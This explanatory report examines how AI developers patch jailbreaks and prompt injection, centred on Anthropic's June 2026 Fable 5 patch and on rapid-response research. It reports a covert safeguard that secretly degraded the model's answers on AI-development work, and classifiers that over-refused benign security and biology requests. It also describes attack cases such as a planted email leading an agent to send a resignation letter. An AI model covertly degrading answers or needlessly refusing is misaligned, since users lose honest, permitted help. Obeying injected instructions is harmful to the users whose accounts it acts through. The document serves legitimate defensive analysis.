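# Rapid patching of AI models: what it protects against and what it breaks

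## What is a model patch, and why do AI companies depend on patching?

A model patch is any change a company makes to a deployed AI system to close a known exploit or correct a known failure. An exploit is a repeatable way to make an AI system or other program do something its makers meant to prevent. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the large language models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude to refuse dangerous requests, and they put further safeguards around the models. They release the models knowing that people will find ways past those safeguards, so they rely on closing each gap quickly.

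A jailbreak is an exploit in which a user's prompt gets a model past its safeguards. A mild example is a prompt that makes a chatbot recite its system prompt, the instructions its operator places before every conversation. Anthropic does not regard this as a cybersecurity risk and publishes Claude's system prompts itself. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal because it worked for questions about hacking, weapons and sexual content, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

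In a prompt injection, an attacker can take over a model's behaviour without talking to it, by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

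### Where a patch can go

The system prompt is the easiest place to patch a model. A developer edits the instructions, new conversations use the new text, and restoring the old text undoes the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July 2026, explains that the company keeps its rules on when an agent must ask the user for confirmation in the system prompt, partly so that it can update them quickly if a problem turns up. But a prompt edit also affects conversations that didn't need fixing. OpenAI had shipped earlier models with extra cautionary text to stop them from overwriting users' files. It trained this caution into GPT-5.6 so that GPT-5.6 could work more independently without the text.

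A written instruction also works only to the extent that the model follows it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested three jailbreak methods on two small models, Gemma-9B and Mistral-7B. The attacks always succeeded when the models had a written safety prompt, and never succeeded when they had a learned prefix, which is a small set of extra trained parameters. On Gemma, the prefix did as well as an improved version of the whole model.

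A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A company can replace it, or restore the old one, without changing the main model. Retraining a classifier takes longer than editing a prompt. Anthropic needed a little under three weeks in June 2026 to produce and release a new one for its model Claude Fable 5 (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Moving an existing classifier's threshold takes less work. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, and it can widen or narrow the band this way.

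Classifiers disrupt users when they block harmless requests. These errors are called false positives, and a stricter classifier produces more of them. To reduce the disruption, companies use a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Blocked Fable 5 requests, for example, go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers also miss some harmful content. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Some of OpenAI's newest classifiers monitor the main model's internal activity, which differs between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one.

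A patch can also change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and produce the model's behavior. Fine-tuning does this by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The fullest public account of such a patch is OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an agent, a model that can act for the user. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent, and in one test the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks the second model had found and released it to every Atlas user, along with stronger safeguards around the model. OpenAI did not publish how long the retraining took.

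A fix in the weights stays with the model wherever it is deployed and needs no outside check. It is also the hardest kind of fix to undo cleanly, because the company must return to the entire earlier version, which brings back the original flaw and loses any other improvements. It can also disrupt the most other behaviours, because they all depend on the same weights. In a small example of this, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6's training data where earlier models had refused too many or too few biology requests. The flagship model, Sol, then handled 98.9% of harmless biology requests without refusing needlessly, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but the score for safe answers to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%.

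Some fixes change only the product around the model, such as what the agent can click on, which accounts it can reach, or when it must stop and ask. These are mostly ordinary software changes and can be very quick. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking of the model could take control of the session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Engineers can usually reverse such changes like any other software update, and the side effects tend to stay within the changed feature.

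Finally, a company can change who gets access. It can ban an account, reserve risky abilities for people who have proved their identity, or switch the model off. These measures can take effect at once and don't change the model, but they can cut off more people than necessary. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everybody. It restored access nineteen days later, after the government had lifted the order. A company can also restrict particular users without cutting them off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training its September 2026 model to refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

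### From report to release

As people report jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, OpenAI says, "we reproduce, mitigate and retest for them so that gaps are addressed." Including the release of the fix, the loop has five steps: report, reproduce, mitigate, retest and release.

Patching starts with a report. Many reports come from red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for over a month, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran several rounds of its own tests. OpenAI let these testers see things an attacker could not, including the monitoring model's reasoning.

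Outsiders have a harder time reporting exploits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Even if the later steps are fast, they don't help when the person who found an exploit cannot reach the right team.

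Next, staff reproduce the attack to confirm that it works and to see how broadly it works. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI treated testers' attacks as universal only after they produced forbidden answers on several different examples. It then tried them on longer tests in which the model must carry out hacking tasks over many steps. Judging how serious a finding is remains partly subjective. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 based on what a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would take and how easily others could find the technique. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors.

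Mitigation means choosing which of the layers to change, and one round of testing can lead to changes in several. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week to discuss the biological safeguards of two products. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to product changes, some to fixes in OpenAI's policy enforcement, and some to further training of classifiers.

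The retest shows whether the fix works. It usually measures the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. For example, OpenAI tested Sol on a set of hacking tasks called CyberGym, using the strongest universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after further mitigations, though the 0% applies only to that attack. OpenAI also reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported by launch, but UK AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

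A retest must also check for regressions, meaning behaviours that worked before an update and fail after it, including old failures that return. A single test case that the old version passed and the new version fails is a negative flip. To catch these, developers keep a regression suite, a stored set of tests covering past failures and required behaviours that every new version must pass. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra this way against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

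Deployment closes the exposure window, the time between attackers' first use of an exploit and the moment the fix protects everyone affected. The window may have opened long before anybody filed a report, so a company that fixes every report in a day can still leave users exposed for months. After release, OpenAI keeps a rapid response team and continues its automated attacks on the live system. In August 2026, about a month after launch, it was publishing new jailbreak and prompt-injection tests for an update to GPT-5.6.

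### Why companies do not wait for a perfect defence

Developers say that if they held a model back until nobody could jailbreak it, they would never release it. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

AI companies depend on patching because no one gives a model a complete rule for what to refuse. The model instead forms an approximate boundary from training examples of requests to answer and requests to turn away. Better examples sharpen the boundary, but as CNAS points out, no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so some forbidden requests will always land on the permitted side. An attacker needs to find only one. Attack methods also improve. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a defence that had survived over 1,700 hours of red-teaming without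 a universal jailbreak, and the next month UK AISI introduced a stronger method of attack. A company that had waited for the January defence would have been well protected against the attacks known then, but not necessarily against later ones.

Developers also argue that a safeguard can be useful without being perfect. OpenAI reasons that serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker has to put in much more effort and gets worse results, so OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about narrow ones. On this view, a patch can be worth having even if another exploit appears the following week, provided that attacks remain difficult and soon stop working. OpenAI also sees a disadvantage in delay, because it judges its models better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting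 them and expects that advantage for defenders to narrow.

These arguments are reasonable, but they come from firms that make money by releasing models. There are also choices other than patching and waiting. David C advises engineers to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and to use ordinary code to limit what the system could then do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. The access programmes described above partly apply the same idea by releasing the model widely but holding back its most dangerous uses.

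### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

The word "patch" comes from software, and it can overstate what a fix to a language model achieves. In SQL injection, an old attack, somebody types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries remove the cause by keeping commands and data apart, so the database never treats the input as an instruction, whatever the attacker types. David C explains that language models have no equivalent because they have no separate channel for instructions and only predict what comes next in a run of text. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, and both help. But a filter that blocks known bad phrases is unreliable, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways.

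A model's flaws are also often harder to pin down than a program's, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, because data shapes a model, whereas a programmer's logic shapes a program. A programmer can read the code, replace the faulty line and work out which other parts of the program depend on it. Software patches break things too, but programmers can then read the code to investigate. Because engineers can't simply delete a jailbreak from a model's weights, they train the model on examples until it refuses. This changes numbers that the model also uses for coding and medical advice, so they then run tests to see what else has changed, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to include. Patching a classifier instead leaves the main model unchanged, but a classifier is also a trained model with its own approximate boundary, so the same problem remains.

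Experts disagree about how far this limits patching. Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programmes by arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, writing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

That leaves two answers to test. One is that rapid patching lowers total risk because closed exploits stay closed, each new one takes attackers more effort to find than the last, and attackers have less time to use each one. The other is that patching mainly moves the risk. Attackers may reword the attack, a stricter classifier may block honest users' requests, older copies may never receive the fix, or retraining may disturb some behaviour that nobody is testing.

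## What did the Fable 5 patch of June 2026 fix, and what did it cost?

Anthropic's June 2026 patch to Claude Fable 5 is a good first case for these two answers because it closed a known exploit within three weeks but, as Anthropic acknowledged, made things worse for some honest users. The patch followed a public dispute over whether the exploit was dangerous.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of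 testing, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short first round.

Fable 5 was blocking a lot of harmless work even before Anthropic patched it, and security researchers noticed immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards, SC Media reported.

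Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing the model that same week. They found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

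Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models without government approval. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

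### How serious was the bypass?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported. As CyberScoop described the reasoning, if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, so could the country's adversaries. The warning had also come from a trusted source, Amazon, which had been among the first companies with access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. One official told Axios that no other model reached the level Mythos had set. On this view, what the safeguards were holding back mattered more than the particular answers Amazon's researchers had obtained.

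Anthropic reviewed those answers and found that the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that adds so little to what other models can already do would score 0.

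Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. She and other security professionals also signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the material in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have exposed, which was closer to the government's worry. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse. Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of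 the shutdown, described only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not mention the exploit code until 30 June.

The jailbreak was not the only cause of the order, so the order alone doesn't show how severe the jailbreak was. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, Herrera and Nolan write, citing the Washington Post, and officials were already unhappy about which foreign organisations Anthropic had let use Mythos. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that the order had gone out without a review by other agencies and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

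The government's complaint was partly about speed. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. But Anthropic had only days, and training and releasing a new classifier took it more than two weeks. Its practical options were to pause access or make the existing filters stricter, and either would have affected ordinary users first.

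### The safety margin

Both sides were arguing about a request that Anthropic had blocked mainly as a precaution. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits, which is part of the job for many security professionals but also of obvious use to criminals.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.
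- Benign work, such as debugging, secure coding and fixing known flaws.

Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the first two groups. If Anthropic set the boundary exactly at the edge of the second group, any small error would let a dangerous request through. It therefore sets the boundary further out, so the classifiers also block a large share of the low-risk group and some benign work. Anthropic made this extra band, called the safety margin, much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would block more requests from honest users.

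The margin also reduces the damage from a jailbreak, because a prompt that only slightly misleads the classifier will usually get an answer from inside the margin, where answers are probably harmless. Anthropic says every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, was of this kind. The government's claim that someone had beaten a safeguard and Anthropic's claim that they had gained very little by it could therefore both be true.

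### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic trained the new classifier specifically on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

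But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so these blocks are false positives by its own definition. After the relaunch, Luta Security complained in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* of guardrails that "trip over defensive work and fall back to weaker models."

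The direct gain in security was probably small. Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it, someone repeating Amazon's technique would still get much the same help. If Anthropic is right about the exploit's severity, the patch closed an exploit that barely helped attackers, and its drawbacks fell on programmers.

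The patch helped end the shutdown, which was far worse for users than a few extra blocks. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's announcement referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Besides adding the new classifier, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reported, so the lifting of the controls doesn't show that officials thought the patch alone was enough.

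### When is the trade worth making?

Even a small rise in the false-positive rate affects many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A patch raises the classifier's catch rate from 90% to 99%, but also raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 1.5%.

| | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
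|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 99 | 9 more |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 | 9 fewer |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | about 14,999 | about 5,000 more |

The patch cuts the number of missed harmful requests by 90%. For each additional harmful request it stops, it also blocks about 556 more harmless ones. After the patch, about 1 in 150 blocked requests is harmful.

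Whether the patch is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. If stopping a harmful request prevents damage worth *H* on average, and blocking a harmless one costs the user *c*, the patch is worth making when 9*H* is greater than 5,000*c*, or when *H* is more than about 556 times *c*. If a false positive wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, the average harmful request would have to cause more than $556 of damage to justify the patch. Requests for help with a biological weapon would easily exceed that threshold. Even if only one such request in 10,000 led to an attack, and the attack did $100 million of damage, the average would be $10,000 per request.

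*H* should include only the damage that the attacker could not have done otherwise. If free tools give the same answer, *H* is close to zero and the patch isn't worth even a small inconvenience. Anthropic and the government could therefore agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about the patch. The government was considering what attackers could do with Mythos-level hacking, while Anthropic was considering what this technique had produced.

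A fallback lowers *c*, because an answer from Opus 4.8 is usually better than no answer. But some users still lose more than others from a false positive. A hobbyist might lose a minute, while a security team responding to an attack could lose much more, and if the false positive leaves its work unfinished, somebody is less safe. Moussouris objected to the controls on similar grounds, arguing that defenders need the best tools to find and fix bugs before attackers use them.

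The trade-off also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful instead of 100, the same patch would stop 900 more of them and block about 4,950 more harmless ones, or between five and six for each additional harmful request stopped. A company can therefore block fewer harmless requests for each harmful one it stops by applying its strictest filter only where harmful requests are common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes such a system. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic for anything related to cybersecurity, and a separate language model then examines only what the probe flagged.

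The example also counts each request separately, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 10 tries on average before the patch and about 100 after it. The extra tries take time and give the company more chances to notice the account. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works will reuse it.

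### How the cost changed over the summer

Users could see when the cybersecurity and biology filters had switched them to another model. But at launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers when it detected work on developing frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible by openly switching flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

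Anthropic had hidden this safeguard partly to avoid false positives. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it, whereas an invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and released quickly. It warned that users might see more false positives with the visible safeguard while it refined the classifiers. Still, a hidden false positive does the user more harm than a visible one, because somebody who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it and has no reason to try another model or report the mistake.

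The biology filters were the broadest. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, and estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company replaced the classifier on 7 August. Staff rewrote the rules for what it should block, describing harmless uses in detail and consulting experts on the changes. They then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology fallbacks, where a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians with more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, by then Claude Opus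 5, so professional biologists gained little.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with looser cybersecurity filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in one place, and about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in another. These are different measures, and both reductions came not only from better accuracy but also from a rule change that lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks people from developing exploits, and from searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders.

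Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, under the changed rules, Anthropic was allowing a more capable model to do this for the general public. That fits the company's original claim that the researchers' finding was minor, and suggests that much of what the June patch blocked had not been worth blocking.

The filters remain stricter than those on Opus 5. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, which would more than reverse the June increase. The company now relies more on checking the identity of people whose jobs involve the riskier tasks. By November, security teams could apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

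### Did protection hold?

The published cybersecurity tests are fairly reassuring. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling on Anthropic's test of whether they catch harmful requests, so that test can't reveal small differences. In a harder test, an automated attacker had 400 calls to the model to complete an offensive hacking task, and could change its approach whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

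Outside testers had little success either. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers ended up with a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done the same without Fable 5.1, though this is an expectation, not a test result. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics and got useful answers on two, both dual-use.

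In these tests, protection held for the things Anthropic still tries to block. Some of what the testers obtained would have counted as a bypass under the June rules. For example, Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs demonstrating them, both of which Anthropic now permits. Anthropic has also found no jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale, but less serious ones may exist.

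Even with equal resistance, a successful jailbreak would be more useful to an attacker than it was in June, because the safeguards now protect a stronger model. With the safeguards switched off, the model behind Fable 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 88.4% for its predecessor. Anthropic cites this increase in ability as its reason for keeping a wide safety margin.

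The evidence on biology is much thinner. Anthropic says it verified that the August classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gave no catch rate for the old or new version. Fallbacks could fall by 85% because the classifier had become more accurate or more lenient, and only the catch rates would show which. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers or a system prompt and found that it handled long conversations about biological weapons worse than Mythos 5 had. The system prompt and other safeguards help make up the difference, so Fable 5.1 depends more heavily on these protections, for which Anthropic has published no figures.

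## Does closing one exploit stop the next one?

A patch usually stops the attack that prompted it and often stops close variants, such as a lightly edited prompt. Skilled testers who look for a different way in still tend to find one, so an attacker who searches for a new technique will probably succeed eventually. Against such an attacker, earlier patches help if they make the search longer, more expensive or easier to notice.

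Published results are easy to misread because they come from two kinds of test. In a test on known attacks, a company replays prompts that worked against an earlier system, and good results show that those exploits are still closed. In a test on new attacks, people or automated attackers get time to find a way past the current system, and only this kind of test can show whether exploits are getting harder to find.

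### The 2024 case for rapid response

In 2024 a group of researchers proposed that AI companies respond quickly to new jailbreaks rather than wait for a perfect defence, an approach they called rapid response. No safeguard had withstood every attack, and attackers had broken many published defences within hours of release. The researchers tested whether a company that had seen only a handful of successful jailbreaks could block the whole class each one belonged to. Their experiment is still some of the best evidence that one patch can close many exploits.

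The benchmark RapidResponseBench tests how well a defence adapts to newly discovered attacks. It uses six jailbreak strategies and three target models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After adapting to a few successful examples of each strategy, or only one in the hardest setting, the defence is tested on two sets of attacks. The first contains new prompts made with the same strategies. The second contains variants of those strategies that were not in the examples, which an attacker might try once the original stopped working. The benchmark also measures how often the defended system refuses ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

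One example is too little to train on, so all five methods the researchers tested begin by generating more. A language model summarises the observed jailbreak's strategy and writes new prompts that apply the same strategy to other forbidden requests, a step the researchers call proliferation. They generated up to 1,000 attempts per strategy, which gave them roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts for each target model. Many attempts did not copy the original attack faithfully, but enough did to be useful.

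The five methods use these prompts in different ways:

- Guard fine-tuning trains the safety classifier that screens incoming requests, using the multiplied attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- Guard few-shot leaves the classifier's weights alone. For each new request, it finds the five most similar known attacks and shows them to the classifier as examples.
- The embedding method turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fits a simple statistical model that separates attacks from harmless prompts.
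- The regex method has a language model write text-matching rules for phrases typical of the attacks, and blocks any prompt that matches a rule.
- The defence prompt method has a language model write short safety reminders, and attaches one to any incoming prompt that resembles a known attack.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After seeing one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the first set and more than 15 on the unfamiliar variants. If an attack had worked 48% of the time, a 240-fold cut would reduce that to 0.2%, and a 15-fold cut to 3.2%.

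Much of this protection came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original jailbreaks, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over both sets. With the full set of new examples, this fell to about 1.3%. In the same comparison, attack success rates roughly halved for the regex and embedding methods. The defence prompt method initially did better than regex and guard fine-tuning but hardly improved with more examples. These results are encouraging for a company with plenty of computing power, because it can generate examples far more easily than it can wait for real attacks.

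Guard fine-tuning also caused only a small rise in refusals of harmless WildChat requests. The researchers had set the classifier's threshold so that the system refused as often as before on the training data. They concluded that the classifier had got better at recognising jailbreaks rather than just blocking more of everything. But they warned that the original classifier had probably never been trained on WildChat, so part of the good result may come from the classifier adapting to that kind of conversation.

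The low refusal figure can also mislead because it is an average over ordinary conversations, most of which are far from anything a model should refuse. A patch is most likely to block harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as debugging requests in the case of Fable 5, so the average can hide a large increase in refusals for programmers or biologists.

The 15-fold figure covers new variants of the six strategies, and the defence could perform quite differently against a seventh. The researchers did not study attackers who know how the defence adapts, and they warned that such attackers might design around it. They also expected rapid response to work only if a company can learn of an attack and fix it before much harm follows, and if each failure is fairly minor. If a single answer could cause a disaster, fixing the exploit afterwards would be too late.

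### Known attacks mostly stay closed

The rapid response experiment used models that are now old, and all but GPT-4o are also small. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 come closest to repeating it on a frontier model. OpenAI took cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and reran them against Astra and its safeguards. None produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI then tried systematic variations of established attacks, and these didn't produce a working exploit either. These results fit the 2024 finding that a defence can learn to block a family of attacks, not just the exact prompts it has seen.

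OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports tests of the main model without classifiers. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures probably come from the fixed set of prompts that OpenAI describes in Astra's system card. Automated attackers wrote those prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI therefore expected the earlier models to score badly, and the comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. Suppose two models each fail against 10% of all possible attacks but have unrelated weaknesses. If somebody collects 100 attacks that beat the first model and tries them on both, the first model will refuse none and the second about 90. The second model will look far more robust, although an attacker starting afresh would find both equally easy to break.

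OpenAI tested whether Astra had learned more than a list of old attacks. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. In a separate test, automated attackers could converse with the model and adapt to its answers. These attackers were also absent from training, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from the ones it had trained against. Astra beat earlier models here too, on a strict measure that counts a success only if the model withstands every attempt the attacker can make. This is better evidence of general improvement than the 91.5%, although OpenAI built both the attackers and the defence.

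The results for prompt injection follow a similar pattern. In OpenAI's automated tests with malicious instructions hidden in outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions earlier in the year. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol when attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario. That is a big improvement, but figures for single attempts can make a model seem safer than it is. At a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

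Some of Astra's improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means it refused nearly five times as many. In OpenAI's own biology test, that share fell much less, from 98.9% to 97.8%, and OpenAI's broader tests found fewer needless refusals than before. The side effects therefore seem to depend on the subject, as they did with Fable 5.

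### Testers keep finding new attacks

In 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI put rapid response into practice in weekly sessions on biological safeguards. UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI probed it again, free to change strategy whenever OpenAI closed an exploit. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found as a test set for improving its monitoring.

UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and they triggered many moderation flags along the way. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The patches hadn't eliminated exploits, but they had made the search for one likely to be noticed. This is some of the best evidence for repeated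 patching, because it comes from people who were trying to find new attacks.

Xander Davies of UK AISI's red team said in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), that the team had spent about 10 minutes breaking one model and more than seven hours breaking another released six months later. That is at least a 42-fold increase. But the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes included little searching for one. The models were also separate releases, so the difference reflects every change between them, not just patches. Davies calls attack time a rough measure but still considers the change real progress.

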